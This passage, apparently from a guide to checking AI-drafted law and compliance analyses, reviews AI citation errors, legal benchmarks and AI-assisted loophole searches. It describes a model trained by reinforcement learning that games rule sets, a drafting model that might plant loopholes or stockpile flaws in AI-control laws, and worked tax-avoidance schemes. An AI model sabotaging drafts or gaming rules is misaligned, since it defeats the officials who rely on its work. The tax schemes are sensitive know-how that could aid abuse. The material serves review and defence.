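When the text leaves a number open, a careful person would ask the sponsor, but a language model may just pick one, and people do this too. *Rules, Computation and Politics* found three kinds of small, unnoticed choices in the programming of France's housing benefits. The office should therefore require the encoder, whether a person or a model, to list every choice that the text did not settle.

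The three checks are not equally good at finding this fault. Each version gives exactly one result for every day, so a solver would accept either. In both, a longer delay means a larger waiver, so a test of direction would pass too. Comparing the two versions exposes the problem at once:

| Meter replaced on day | Waiver starts at the deadline | Waiver starts at the report |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0 |
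| 31 | 2 | 62 |
| 45 | 30 | 90 |
| 60 | 60 | 120 |

Day 31 is the most useful row for the sponsor. If the waiver is backdated to the day of the report, a one-day delay costs the city 62 per customer. That gives the Department a strong reason to meet the deadline but looks harsh. If the sponsor prefers the milder version, section 3 could say that the customer owes no water charges "for the period from the day after the deadline until the day the meter is replaced". The drafter would still need to say whether that period includes the day of replacement, and whether the 30 days include the day of the report.

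Counting the day of replacement would raise the waiver for day 45 from 30 to 32 if the 30 days include the day of the report, and from 28 to 30 if they do not. Once the sponsor settles these points, the council can publish the chosen column of the table with the ordinance, and the Department can use it to test its billing software.

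## Checking AI-written compliance analyses

Suppose that a year after the sample ordinance takes effect, the council asks whether the Department has obeyed it, and the Department has a language model write the answer. That answer is a compliance analysis. A reviewer can take it apart into a list of requirements, the evidence for each, a judgement on each, and an overall conclusion. Each part can fail in its own way:

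| Part | Text in the analysis | Fault | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Replace stolen meters within 30 days | Leaves out "free of charge" | List the duties from the law and compare |
| Evidence | Replacement took 22 days on average | An average hides the late ones | Ask what the evidence would look like if the Department were breaking the rule |
| Judgement | 41 days is in time, counting only working days | The ordinance says "days" | Apply the text to cases near the limit |
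| Conclusion | The Department complies | Covers only thefts reported online | Compare the conclusion with what the evidence covers |

The reviewer should list the requirements before reading the analysis, because a missing duty is hard to notice in a list that looks complete. A program can help by finding every "shall" and "must". In the sample ordinance, it would find the duty in section 2 but miss section 3, which uses neither word but in effect forbids the Department from billing a customer whose replacement is late.

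The average of 22 days fails the evidence test because it could be the same even if a tenth of customers had waited 60 days. The reviewer therefore asks for the dates of each report and each replacement, and finds another fault in the ordinance, which doesn't require the Department to record when a customer reports a theft. If staff log only the day they open a work order, a customer who phoned two weeks earlier will seem to have waited two weeks less than they did. The council could require the Department to record the date of every report and send the customer a copy.

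Judgements should allow "cannot tell" as well as "met" and "not met". A model that has to choose between "met" and "not met" may answer "met" when evidence is missing, and the overall conclusion will then look firmer than it is.

### Deloitte's review of Australia's welfare penalties

Australia can suspend or cancel unemployment payments when people miss obligations such as appointments. A largely automated system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, applies these penalties. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte, under a A$440,000 contract, to assess whether the system complied with law and policy. Deloitte's final report is dated 4 July 2025.

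Three days earlier, an official had sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, of which nine were broken links and three concerned page numbers. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations later released the list with other correspondence. The official had evidently clicked on links, but the report's invented books and articles had no links.

Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed the errors after publication. The report cited two books by the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. When the Australian Financial Review asked about the errors on 22 August, Deloitte assured the department that they were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later the newspaper pointed out an invented quotation in the text. Deloitte had attributed two sentences to "Justice Davis" in *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading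 case on Robodebt, the government's earlier automated debt scheme. The judge's name is Davies, and the report cited paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court order, which do not exist.

In a letter that the Department of Finance released, Deloitte explained that its staff had used AI for two "publishing related tasks" at the end of the project. The AI shortened a summary of the *Amato* case, and it completed and formatted the citations. Even a task that seems clerical, such as completing a citation, can introduce errors, because the model has to supply the missing details and may invent them. Deloitte's reviewers caught some of the errors and missed others. With the department's consent, Deloitte had also used a tool based on GPT-4o to help analyse the system's computer code.

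The department then checked the footnotes one by one. Australian Financial Review's *Deloitte's AI-tainted Employment Department Report Was Worse Than First Thought* (2025) reports 59 potentially inaccurate references. One cited nonexistent sections of the Social Security (Administration) Act, 42UC to 42UO. In a compliance analysis this is worse than citing an invented book, because the Act is the standard for judging the system. The department also made errors in its check. It marked citations placing the same article in two different journals as accurate, and it flagged a wrong report number in footnotes 52 and 79 but accepted it in footnotes 85 and 132. A program that compared the entries with one another would have caught both inconsistencies.

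In September the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations demanded the final instalment back, A$97,587.11 or about 22% of the fee, and Deloitte repaid it. A corrected report appeared on 3 October, and the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026. In a letter, Deloitte's chief executive apologised and admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed" (Deloitte, 2025). By December the partner responsible was leaving the firm and the Department of Finance was asking other agencies about Deloitte's work, according to *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a Financial Review article reprinted by amediadragon. Western Australia later asked Deloitte for money back over a universities report that contained fake references and wrong sums, according to Stanciuc's *WA seeks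 Deloitte refund over flawed AI-aided report* (2026).

### Did Deloitte's findings stand?

Deloitte and the department both maintained that the corrections changed none of the findings or recommendations. Rudge disagreed, arguing that nobody could trust the recommendations because AI had done the core analysis (Tadros and Karp, 2025, *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*). He also noticed that the corrected report sometimes replaced one fake reference with five or more real ones, which suggested to him that the original claim "wasn't based on any one particular evidentiary source" (quoted in the AI Incident Database).

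Deloitte's list of replacement citations supports Rudge on that point. Deloitte replaced six citations to different pages of one invented book with citations to the same real chapter. It replaced an invented article on social security with a real one, by the same author, about how the office of Australia's information commissioner is organised. Someone who had read a source before making a claim would not need to replace it with one on another subject. The claims that relied on academic literature therefore deserve little trust until someone checks them.

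The main finding has better support. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025), the corrected summary of the review, concluded that the firm could not give assurance that the system's decisions were sound. The law requires an official to make a decision before some penalties apply, and Deloitte found no evidence that the system had ever allowed for one. The department had already published three incidents that affected at least 1,326 people, and had paused several kinds of penalty. The Commonwealth Ombudsman had separately found that hundreds of payment suspensions were unlawful, according to Tadros and Karp. So the finding probably stands, but the code analysis needs its own check. Programmers could trace a random sample of the tool's results back to the code.

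The welfare system also shows how sound evidence can be used to support the wrong conclusion. Deloitte found that the software ran stably and that in two of the three incidents it had worked as designed, but its designers had mistranslated the rules. An analyst who assumed that stable software makes lawful decisions would have wrongly approved the system. In September 2024 the department ordered a pause in one type of cancellation, but the system then wrongly cancelled 45 more people's payments. Although the order showed what the department intended, an analyst could not have relied on it to conclude that the cancellations had stopped.

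Readers should also check an analysis's stated limits. Even the corrected statement includes a notice that Deloitte had generally not tried to verify its sources independently and that nobody should rely on the statement as legal advice.

### Comparing models with lawyers on the EU AI Act

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models judge compliance with the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. Companies rarely publish the technical documentation that assessors read, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write fictional examples. The model described a fictional system, planned whether and how the system would breach one article of the Act, and wrote an excerpt of documentation to match. This produced 120 excerpts covering eight uses of AI and five articles, on subjects like risk management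 and human oversight.

Three people with legal training, from a team of six, rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten language models did the same, and the researchers compared each model's score with the median human score. Their main measure was weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the share of excerpts that the model scored $i$ and the humans scored $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the expected share if the two sets of scores were unrelated. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The table shows four of the ten models. Bias is the model's average score minus the humans', so a positive number means the model was too lenient.

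| Model | Weighted kappa | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | −0.225 |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | −0.067 |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | +0.458 |
| o3-mini | 0.624 | +0.742 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored within one point of the humans on all but 7 excerpts. That is impressive for a model from 2025, but it doesn't show how often the model would give a false clearance. Because the kappa formula squares the differences, a one-point disagreement counts a sixteenth as much as a four-point one. If an office treats 4 as a pass, a model that gives 4 where the lawyers gave 3 clears a doubtful system, and its kappa barely drops. The weakest model, o3-mini, gave higher scores than the humans on 54.2% of the excerpts and lower scores on only 1.7%.

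Telling GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its scores worse on the other measures. Raising the pass mark may work better, because GPT-4o ranked the excerpts about as well as GPT-5 did and mainly scored them too high.

The human scores are not a very reliable standard either. Agreement among the raters was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which the researchers considered too low for strong conclusions. One excerpt on credit scoring got a 1 and two 5s. The median was 5, so a model that also gave it a 1 would have been four points off. No court had yet interpreted the Act, so nobody could settle which score was right.

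The invented documentation also makes the task easier than real work. Each model received the one relevant article and a short text about it, so it could not miss a requirement or overlook evidence in another file. Real assessors may also read source code and interview staff. The human raters gave the excerpts a median plausibility score of 4 out of 5, but a breach that a model wrote on request may be easier to spot than one a company has a reason to hide. Scores may also drop when a compliance analysis must combine dozens of requirements, as they did on the complicated bankruptcy cases.

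### Long tasks with no partial credit

In May 2026, Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, released the Legal Agent Benchmark, a test of longer work. It has more than 1,200 tasks in 24 areas of law, which Harvey grades against over 75,000 criteria written by experts, or about 60 per task. LawNext's *Some thoughts on Harvey's launch of LAB* (2026) describes one task with 57 criteria covering nine legal issues hidden in the documents. A model completes a task only if it meets every criterion. Harvey argues that a memo which catches eight of ten serious risks is not 80% useful, since a missed one could ruin the deal. The same reasoning applies to a compliance analysis, because a single unmet requirement makes "complies" false.

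Leading models completed fewer than 10% of the benchmark's tasks in the first results, according to *Harvey Unveils Initial Results of Legal AI Benchmark LAB* (Baruo, 2026). Newer models probably do better. Even in the first results, the work could have been mostly right, because small error rates add up over a long list of criteria, as they do with citations. If a model has a 0.96 probability of meeting each of a task's 60 criteria, independently of the others, it meets all 60 and completes the task only about 9% of the time.

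The grader's mistakes add up in the same way. If the grader wrongly rejects 1% of the criteria a memo meets, it will fail a perfect memo about 45% of the time. By default, the grader is another language model, according to *CS224R Final Writeup*, a student project that used the benchmark. In that project, changing only the instructions and tools around a model raised the share of criteria met from 40% to 69%, so an office should test the product it plans to use rather than rely on a score for the underlying model.

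Harvey has a commercial interest in how people measure legal AI, and it trains a model for its own product on tasks structured like the benchmark's. Outside evaluators also run the benchmark, but one of them, Vals AI, warns that its results aren't comparable with those of another, Artificial Analysis. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) describes a private set of 120 tasks, which Harvey also built.

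### What a solver-backed check guarantees

Some products use a solver to make the judgement. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a customer's rules. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the customer uploads a document, such as a leave policy, and the product extracts logical rules and a list of variables from it. Once the customer has tested the rules and put them into use, the product translates each answer into values for the variables and checks whether the answer agrees with the rules.

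AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "mathematically rigorous guarantees". As with any encoding, the guarantee covers only the logic. It doesn't cover whether the rules match the law, whether the product translated the answer correctly, or whether the facts are true. If an analysis gives a customer's wait as 28 days, a solver can confirm that 28 is less than 30, but not that the customer actually waited 28 days.

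The variables matter as much as the rules. AWS warns that a "valid" result applies only to what the variables capture. In its example, a student hands in homework late with a fake doctor's note. If the rules have a variable for having a note but none for whether it is genuine, the excuse can pass.

AWS also advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" (*Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy*, 2025). That figure is a maximum, and a buyer still needs to know how many of the remaining errors are false clearances. A feature from June 2026 can revise the rules automatically until they pass the customer's tests (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). This saves work, but it will also carry any mistake in the tests into the rules. Customers should hold back some test cases and run them only after the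 revision.

### The arithmetic of false clearance

Suppose an AI system checks a company against 1,000 requirements, of which 50 are unmet. It flags 40 of those 50 and wrongly flags 95 others:

| | Unmet | Met | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Cleared | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 flags are right, or 30%. Nearly 99% of the clearances are correct, but the other 10 are false clearances. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such a system, because this one is right on 89.5% of the requirements, while a program that cleared everything without reading it would score 95%.

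Busy reviewers tend to check only what the system flags. They will find the 40 breaches and dismiss the 95 false alarms, but however carefully they work, they will miss the other 10 breaches because the system didn't flag them. They may even trust the clearances more, since a system that raises so many false alarms seems overcautious.

The remedy is to check some of the clearances as well, choosing them at random. If $b$ of the 865 are false and the reviewer checks $n$ of them, the chance of missing every false one is

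$$P(\text{miss all}) = \binom{865-b}{n} \Big/ \binom{865}{n}$$

With 10 false clearances and a sample of 100, the probability of finding none is about 0.29, so the reviewer has a 71% chance of finding at least one. The last column of this table shows what the reviewer could conclude from a sample with no errors, at the usual 95% confidence level.

| Clearances checked | Chance of finding at least one of the 10 | If the sample is clean, false clearances number fewer than |
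|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45% | 49 |
| 100 | 71% | 25 |
| 223 | 95% | 10 |

So a clean sample of 100 is decent evidence that there are fewer than 25 false clearances, but it can't show that there are none. Having 24 might be tolerable if the requirements concern filing deadlines, but not if they concern fire exits.

If the sample contains a false clearance, the reviewer should estimate the total and look for the cause. One false clearance in a sample of 100 suggests about nine among the 865, though the true number could easily be several times that. If the model treated a written policy as proof that staff follow it, the reviewer can first check every clearance that relies on one.

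The sample only works if the reviewer judges each requirement from the law and the original evidence before seeing the model's explanation. It also covers only the requirements the model listed, so the reviewer has to go back to the law to find any duty the model left out.

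## Searching for loopholes

A customer can obey every word of the sample ordinance and still stop paying for water. Under section 3 as corrected earlier, with the regulator's approval and a waiver that starts when the 30-day deadline passes, the customer reports a stolen meter and then refuses to let the installer in. The Department misses its deadline, so the customer owes nothing "until the meter is replaced", which can't happen until the customer lets the installer in. At 2 a day, the customer saves 670 by the end of the first year.

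The earlier checks would have missed this. The cross-reference is now right, and an encoding that takes only dates as inputs computes the waiver correctly but has no variable for why the meter came late.

### Why a find proves more than a failed search

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) counts conduct as a way around a law if it complies with the letter of the law, runs contrary to its intent, and makes economic sense. The customer's plan passes all three tests. Nothing in the ordinance requires customers to let the installer in, the council can't have wanted to reward people for blocking a replacement, and refusing costs the customer nothing. A second lawyer can confirm this in a few minutes, whether a person or an AI came up with the plan.

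The plan is less certain to survive in court. Judges might refuse to let a customer profit from a delay the customer caused, much as the Supreme Court rejected the literal reading of the Affordable Care Act. Researchers quoted in Schneier's *AIs Hacking the Law* (2026) think courts neutralize most exploits through interpretation. But the Department would first have to bring a case, and other customers could copy the trick in the meantime. A reviewer only needs to show that the reading is plausible enough to start that dispute.

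A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence. Say a reviewer starts out thinking that a draft is as likely to contain a loophole as not. If the search finds an existing loophole with probability $r$, then the chance that the draft has one after a search finds nothing is

$$P(\text{loophole} \mid \text{nothing found}) = \frac{1 - r}{2 - r}$$

With $r = 0.1$, the chance falls only from 50% to 47%. With $r = 0.6$ it falls to 29%, and with $r = 0.95$ it is still 5%. The value of a failed search therefore depends on $r$, which a drafting office can estimate only from known loopholes.

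### Faults planted by lawyers

One way to get known loopholes is to make them. Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*, took their title from computer security, where a zero-day is a flaw the developer doesn't know about and so has had zero days to fix. They call a flaw in the law a Legal Zero-Day if it meets five conditions:

1. It is a new discovery about how one or more laws work.
2. It takes effect at once, without a lawsuit or an official's decision.
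3. It comes from outside the legal system, so a disruptive new statute doesn't count.
4. It seriously disrupts government or some other part of society.
5. It takes weeks or months to put right.

Their main example is Australia's dual-citizenship crisis. Since 1901, section 44(i) of the constitution has barred citizens of other countries from sitting in parliament. In 2017 it emerged that several members held a second citizenship, in some cases by descent and without knowing it. The deputy prime minister lost his seat, the government's majority was in danger, and the crisis and its by-elections lasted about 18 months. The example shows that a search may have to include other countries' laws. A reviewer who compared the constitution only with other Australian laws would have found nothing wrong, because the problem also depended on foreign citizenship laws. The example doesn't fit the second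 condition perfectly, since some members stayed in parliament until the High Court ruled against them. It also isn't a loophole in the usual sense, because nobody was using the rule to get around anything.

To test whether AI models could find flaws like this, volunteer lawyers planted some in real legislation. Each lawyer chose a law they knew well, looked for a clause that much of the law depended on, and made a small change that seemed to have a sensible purpose. Each of these puzzles took three to ten hours to make. In one, the lawyer narrowed some definitions in a technical law. The new definitions still matched the ordinary meaning of the words and would have looked unremarkable even to lawyers with some knowledge of that law. But anyone who traced their effect on the law's duties would have found that it no longer prohibited a range of conduct that people would expect to be illegal.

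Sadler and Sherburn gave six models the original legislation and the altered act, and asked them to find failures, gaps or loopholes that would seriously impair the law. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 10%, and the other five models scored between 1.9% and 6.7%. Each model had ten attempts at each of nine puzzles, so 10% means nine successes in 90. The margin of error on the best score was 13.5 percentage points, so the true rate could be near zero or above 20%. Diakopoulos (2026) explains in *Legal Zero-Days as a Novel Security Risk for AI Agents* that the margin is wide because there were so few puzzles. Every model failed every attempt at four of the puzzles, and the detection rates for the other five puzzles ranged from 3% to 30%.

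A simple text-comparison program could have listed the altered words, so the models probably had more trouble working out what the changes did than finding them. The scores may be too low because each puzzle had a single correct answer, and a model that found a different, genuine flaw got no credit. But they may also be too high, because the lawyers had cut the laws down to the sections needed to find the fault. The scores also leave out false alarms, so they don't measure how much work the wrong answers would create.

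Repeating the search helps and is cheap. The most expensive model, Claude Opus 4, cost about a dollar per attempt. If a model finds a flaw in 10% of attempts, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of finding it at least once. At 3%, it takes 76. But someone has to read all the false leads, and repeating the search doesn't help with flaws the model can't find.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. The 2026 journal version still covers only six models, none of which had tools or web search. Diakopoulos expects any model would do much better with access to online legal commentary.

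### Known tax schemes

Planted faults may differ from the ones that drafters make by accident. Tax law offers real examples, because the US tax authority, the IRS, publishes a list of schemes it considers abusive. Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, turned 36 known schemes into a dataset called Shelter Check. Most came from the IRS list, and two came from flaws in the same 2017 tax act as the retail glitch. The public descriptions leave out details that a taxpayer would need, so an expert needed at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify each scheme. Each entry contains the relevant law, the taxpayer's situation and goals, the steps of the scheme, and an analysis of why it arguably works. The analyses have 193 steps in total.

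In the first scheme, a foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The foreigner puts it into a trust, and a US taxpayer receives the power to take the trust's property. The US taxpayer then claims the $80 loss. The researchers also wrote a broken version, in which the foreigner receives that power instead, so the US taxpayer has no loss to claim.

They broke all 36 schemes in this way and asked four models whether each was "viable", to which an expert would have answered no every time. In US tax law, "viable" roughly means a scheme has a basis reasonable enough to avoid penalties, even if it might lose in court.

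| Model | Working schemes called viable | Broken schemes called viable |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

The first three are reasoning models, and they still accepted between a third and more than half of the broken schemes. They rejected all 36 when asked whether the scheme was legally correct, but that result isn't informative because the researchers had kept rewriting the broken steps until the models rejected them.

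This matters a great deal in a real search, where most ideas for loopholes don't work. At these rates, if 10 out of 100 ideas work, o3 would approve about 10 good ones and 30 bad ones. A lawyer has to check every loophole that a model approves.

Models were more useful for coming up with ideas. The researchers gave two older models, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the law, the situation and the goals from each entry, and asked them for a complete scheme. A tax expert judged that 11 of o1-preview's 36 schemes would work, and 7 of Claude's.

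One of the 11 appears to be new. It uses a common trust fund, in which several participants pool their investments, and a straddle, a pair of bets in which one gains exactly what the other loses. If the bets are worth 100 each way and the taxpayer owns 90% of the fund, closing the losing bet first gives the taxpayer a loss of 90. The other participants then pay in enough money to reduce the taxpayer's share to 10%. Later in the same tax year, the fund closes the winning bet, and the taxpayer's share of the gain is only 10. The taxpayer can deduct a net loss of 80, although the two bets cancelled out. Closing both bets in one tax year avoids Congress's restrictions on straddles. The other participants take on a matching gain, so the scheme saves tax overall only if they pay little tax on it.

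Blair-Stanek and colleagues searched court decisions and IRS documents for the scheme and found no trace of it. They believe it is the first AI-invented scheme to be publicly disclosed, according to TaxProf Blog's *ChatGPT Generates a Novel Tax Strategy* (2026). The model had a lot of help, because the prompt included the rules on common trust funds and straddles, which it would otherwise have had to find among hundreds of thousands of pages of tax law.

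### Searching encoded law

An encoding allows a more systematic search, because a program can try out combinations of legal steps and compute the tax on each. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, did this for a multinational company that earns money from a patent. A state in their model is a list of facts, such as where each company in the group has its base, which country it is managed from, and who owns or rents the patent. Three actions change the state: creating a subsidiary, licensing the patent and transferring it. The encoded company law determines which actions are possible. The program scores each plan $\gamma$, a sequence of actions, by

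$$u(\gamma) = p(\gamma) - \phi(\gamma)$$

where $p$ is the group's profit after tax and $\phi$ is the cost of setting up the companies.

The program explored 1,000 states per round for up to 50 rounds. It chose them partly at random, at first favouring short plans and then giving more weight to profitable ones. The researchers wanted to compare mediocre plans with good ones. They kept the plans in which the group earned income in all four of the main countries. These plans all describe the same business, so their profits after tax should be nearly equal. But when the researchers sorted the plans by profit, the profits fell in steps, which suggested that different groups of plans used different tax schemes.

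They then counted which legal provisions each group relied on. The most profitable plans used two Dutch provisions almost three times each on average, while no other group averaged more than 0.6 uses of either. Both provisions concern money passing through the Netherlands to low-tax places such as Bermuda. The search had rediscovered the "Dutch sandwich", which real multinationals used until about 2020 as part of a larger scheme.

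The counts weren't enough to identify the rest of that scheme, the "Double Irish", so the researchers used a second program to learn which company structures the profitable plans had in common. It identified an Irish company that was managed from Bermuda and licensed the patent to a Dutch company, which then licensed it to the others.

Every plan this search returns is possible under the encoded rules, so the search avoids the models' tendency to approve schemes that don't work. But it can only combine rules that somebody has encoded, and the researchers chose those rules to illustrate a scheme they already knew. They saw encoding as the main obstacle because the language models of the time weren't good enough at it. The experiments with tax forms showed that newer models are better, so this kind of search may now be practical for much more of the tax code.

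### What newer models find

The evidence from 2026 is more impressive, although there is still no detection rate for the strongest current models. Schneier reports that researchers used language models to look for vulnerabilities in German law and found a substantial number. As far as the researchers know, nobody had recorded any of these before, and they published only those they thought would do no serious harm. Their findings are good evidence that models can find real loopholes, but don't show how many the models missed.

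Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) measured a rate in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They took 32 real sets of rules with known loopholes and removed the amendments that closed those loopholes. They then trained Qwen3-30B, a fairly small open model, by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model received the rules and the scoring system but no instruction to look for loopholes. After each round, the system added a new rule against every trick that had worked.

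In a simulation of airline tickets, the model earned a point for every dollar it saved and 50 points for arriving. One of its plans was to buy a cheaper ticket to a more distant city, get off at the connection, and take only hand luggage, since a checked bag would go on to the final destination. Together, its plans exploited the weaknesses behind nine of the ten known amendments. In the rules on generic drugs, its first successful trick led to a fix that matched a 2003 reform, which stopped drug makers from imposing repeated 30-month delays on a competitor. Later fixes resembled bills that Congress has not passed, though the model may have read about those bills.

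The trained model rediscovered 61% of the historical loopholes. Without the training, it found 54% when the researchers asked it for many plans. A drafting office could therefore get most of the benefit by asking an ordinary model many times. Recall of known loopholes can't explain all of these results, because the untrained model also found 61% of the loopholes planted in a set of invented worlds, where the trained one found 52%. These rates aren't comparable with the 10% in Sadler and Sherburn's test, since here the model had a role, a goal and many attempts.

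Models often refused when the researchers asked directly for loopholes, but almost never refused when the task was to get the highest score. A reviewer should therefore give the model a goal, for example by asking how a customer could legally pay as little as possible for water, and repeat this for everyone the draft affects.

### Ways around the EU AI Act

People can also search for loopholes by hand, and the boundaries that a law draws are a good place to start. Yew and colleagues did this for the EU's AI Act. Complying can cost up to an estimated €400,000 for a single AI system, while fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. Companies thus have good reason to obey the words of the Act while escaping as much of the burden as they can. The researchers looked at three kinds of boundary and found an earlier example for each:

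| Boundary | Possible way around the AI Act | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of the law | Have a person pass on the AI's advice, then argue that the system is not autonomous | Seed producers altered crops with radiation and chemicals to escape EU rules on genetic modification |
| Exemptions | Present commercial development as scientific research | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a research exemption |
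| Categories | Release a teaching tool as a general-purpose model, which has fewer duties | Chrysler designed a car to count as a light truck under US environmental rules |

The entries in the middle column are predictions, since companies had only begun to respond to the Act, and some of the workarounds may fail. For instance, a company might run its AI outside the EU and have a person there pass the results on to European customers. But the Act's introductory text states that, to prevent circumvention, it should cover foreign systems whose output is intended for use in the EU, and a court could well rely on that.

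The method works for any draft. For each definition, exemption and category, the reviewer asks who falls just on the expensive side of the line and what it would cost them to cross it. In the sample ordinance, a baker with a meter in the shop might put a bed in the back room and call the place a dwelling. The reviewer also has to ask who controls each event that starts or ends a right. This second question is needed to find the trick with the installer, because that customer doesn't cross any line. The waiver ends when the Department replaces the meter, and the customer can prevent that.

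### Loopholes inserted by the drafting model

A model that drafts a law could also put in a loophole deliberately, because of its own aims or because someone has tampered with it. Sadler and Sherburn worry about a related danger, that an advanced AI system could collect flaws in the laws meant to control AI and use them when it suited its goals. Their puzzles are a fairly good model of sabotage, since each lawyer tried to write a change that would disable the law but look harmless. The results suggest that a reviewer in 2025 who relied on a single pass by a leading model would have missed at least nine in ten such changes.

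The drafting model can't be relied on to check its own work. When Liu and colleagues asked their trained model whether the loopholes it had found were exploitative, it flagged only 37% of them on average. A model that had deliberately hidden loopholes would presumably flag even fewer.

Bias can have the same effect without any intent to harm. A model may copy a definition that favours one industry because that industry wrote most of the model's source material on the subject. Outsiders can also cause this deliberately. Charlotin (2026), in *AI & Law Stuff*, describes the tactic of publishing one's views on a question that few accessible sources cover, so that the other side's AI will find and adopt them. The example is a French legal question about which of two bodies could review a budget if the government adopted it by ordinance, which has never happened. Similarly, if a trade association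 published the only proposed legal definition of a new technology, a drafting model with web search might well put that definition into a bill.

A reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether a narrow definition is sabotage, bias or an accident. The cause affects how far to trust the rest of the draft, but the reviewer can look for the fault in the same way regardless. Before reading the draft, someone who knows the policy should list 20 or 30 examples of conduct that the law has to cover. The reviewer then applies the draft's definitions and duties to each example. This would probably have exposed the change in the puzzle with the narrowed definitions, because some of the listed conduct would have been legal under the draft.

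The office can also give the same prompt to a model from another company, compare the two drafts' definitions, exceptions and deadlines, and ask who gains from each difference. But if both models searched the web, they may have found the same planted source, so the reviewer needs the list of pages each one used.

If an office tests its own reviewers with planted flaws, it can expect its lawyers to spend three to ten hours on each altered law, or 60 to 200 hours on a set of 20. The office should keep the set private so that it doesn't end up in a model's training data.

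### Getting there before the tax advisers

Drafters can use the same tools, and can search first. *Shelter Check* (Van Durme, Holzenberger and Blair-Stanek, 2022) proposed that Congress or the Treasury use AI to find tax schemes and block them in advance. Software companies already work this way. Microsoft, for example, used a logic-based program to check device drivers for bugs before releasing the drivers (Shapiro, 2026, *Posting Through the Singularity*). There is even more reason to search early in law, because a software company can release a fix quickly while a legislature may need months.

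An early search doesn't guarantee that the drafters win. Say that a draft has ten loopholes and the drafters find six. An equally capable adviser, who finds each of the other four with a probability of 60%, will discover at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.4^4 \approx 0.97$$

This assumes that the two searches are independent. If both sides use the same model, they will tend to find the same loopholes, and the drafters will already have closed those. Models tend to share blind spots, which makes a majority vote among them unreliable but helps the drafters here.

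The advantage disappears if the advisers have better tools. Fox Business' *The AI race to find tax loopholes is on* reports that, when GPT-4 was new, Van Durme warned that a larger, better-funded corporate effort could be making faster progress than the researchers. Advisers also have more time, and can search a law with models released after it passed. A government therefore has to repeat the search on existing law whenever models improve, and it needs experts to examine the results. It also has to want the loopholes closed, and a law's sponsor may privately want to keep one.

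Publishing loopholes can help people exploit them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues shared all 36 of their schemes with IRS researchers but released only five, partly to keep the rest from people who want to avoid tax. A legislature can likewise keep a loophole confidential until it has fixed the draft.

### Repairing the ordinance

Even with the obvious fix, which is to suspend the waiver while a customer refuses access, a customer can still get free water by agreeing to every appointment and being out when the installer comes. When Liu and colleagues extended their training to 100 rounds on five sets of rules, new loopholes likewise kept turning up after earlier ones were patched. The highest scores mostly came early, but the airline rules alone had produced 65 loopholes by the end. Many of the added rules banned the wording of a trick but left its mechanism intact. In a separate test, making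 penalties 20 times larger delayed the model's first loophole but had little effect on how many it found.

The loophole in the ordinance is that the customer decides when the waiver ends. The council could end the waiver once the Department has offered two appointments, but then the Department could offer both at three in the morning. Limiting the waiver to 60 days would be more reliable, because a customer couldn't gain more than 120 from one reported theft, even with a trick that no reviewer has thought of. But after 60 days the Department would no longer lose money by being late, so the sponsor has to decide how much of that pressure to give up.

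## Testing whether readers will interpret the text in the same way

Section 4 of the sample ordinance denies a free replacement to a customer who "failed to take reasonable care of the meter". A customer who left the meter box unlocked for one night may think this covers only gross carelessness. The clerk who handles the claim may think any unlocked box is enough. The wording supports both readings, so each can reach theirs without looking for a loophole. A reviewer can find such disagreements before the vote by having several people apply the draft to the same cases.

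### Ambiguity, vagueness and gaps

Readers can disagree about a law for three reasons, and each needs a different fix. The first is accidental ambiguity, where the wording has two possible readings, as with the start date of the waiver in section 3. The fix is to choose one reading. The second is deliberate vagueness, where lawmakers pick a broad term so that a court or agency can decide individual cases later. "Reasonable care" is usually vague in this way. The third is a gap, where the text doesn't cover a case. If the Department replaces a meter and then learns that the customer had been careless, nothing in the ordinance settles whether it may bill the customer.

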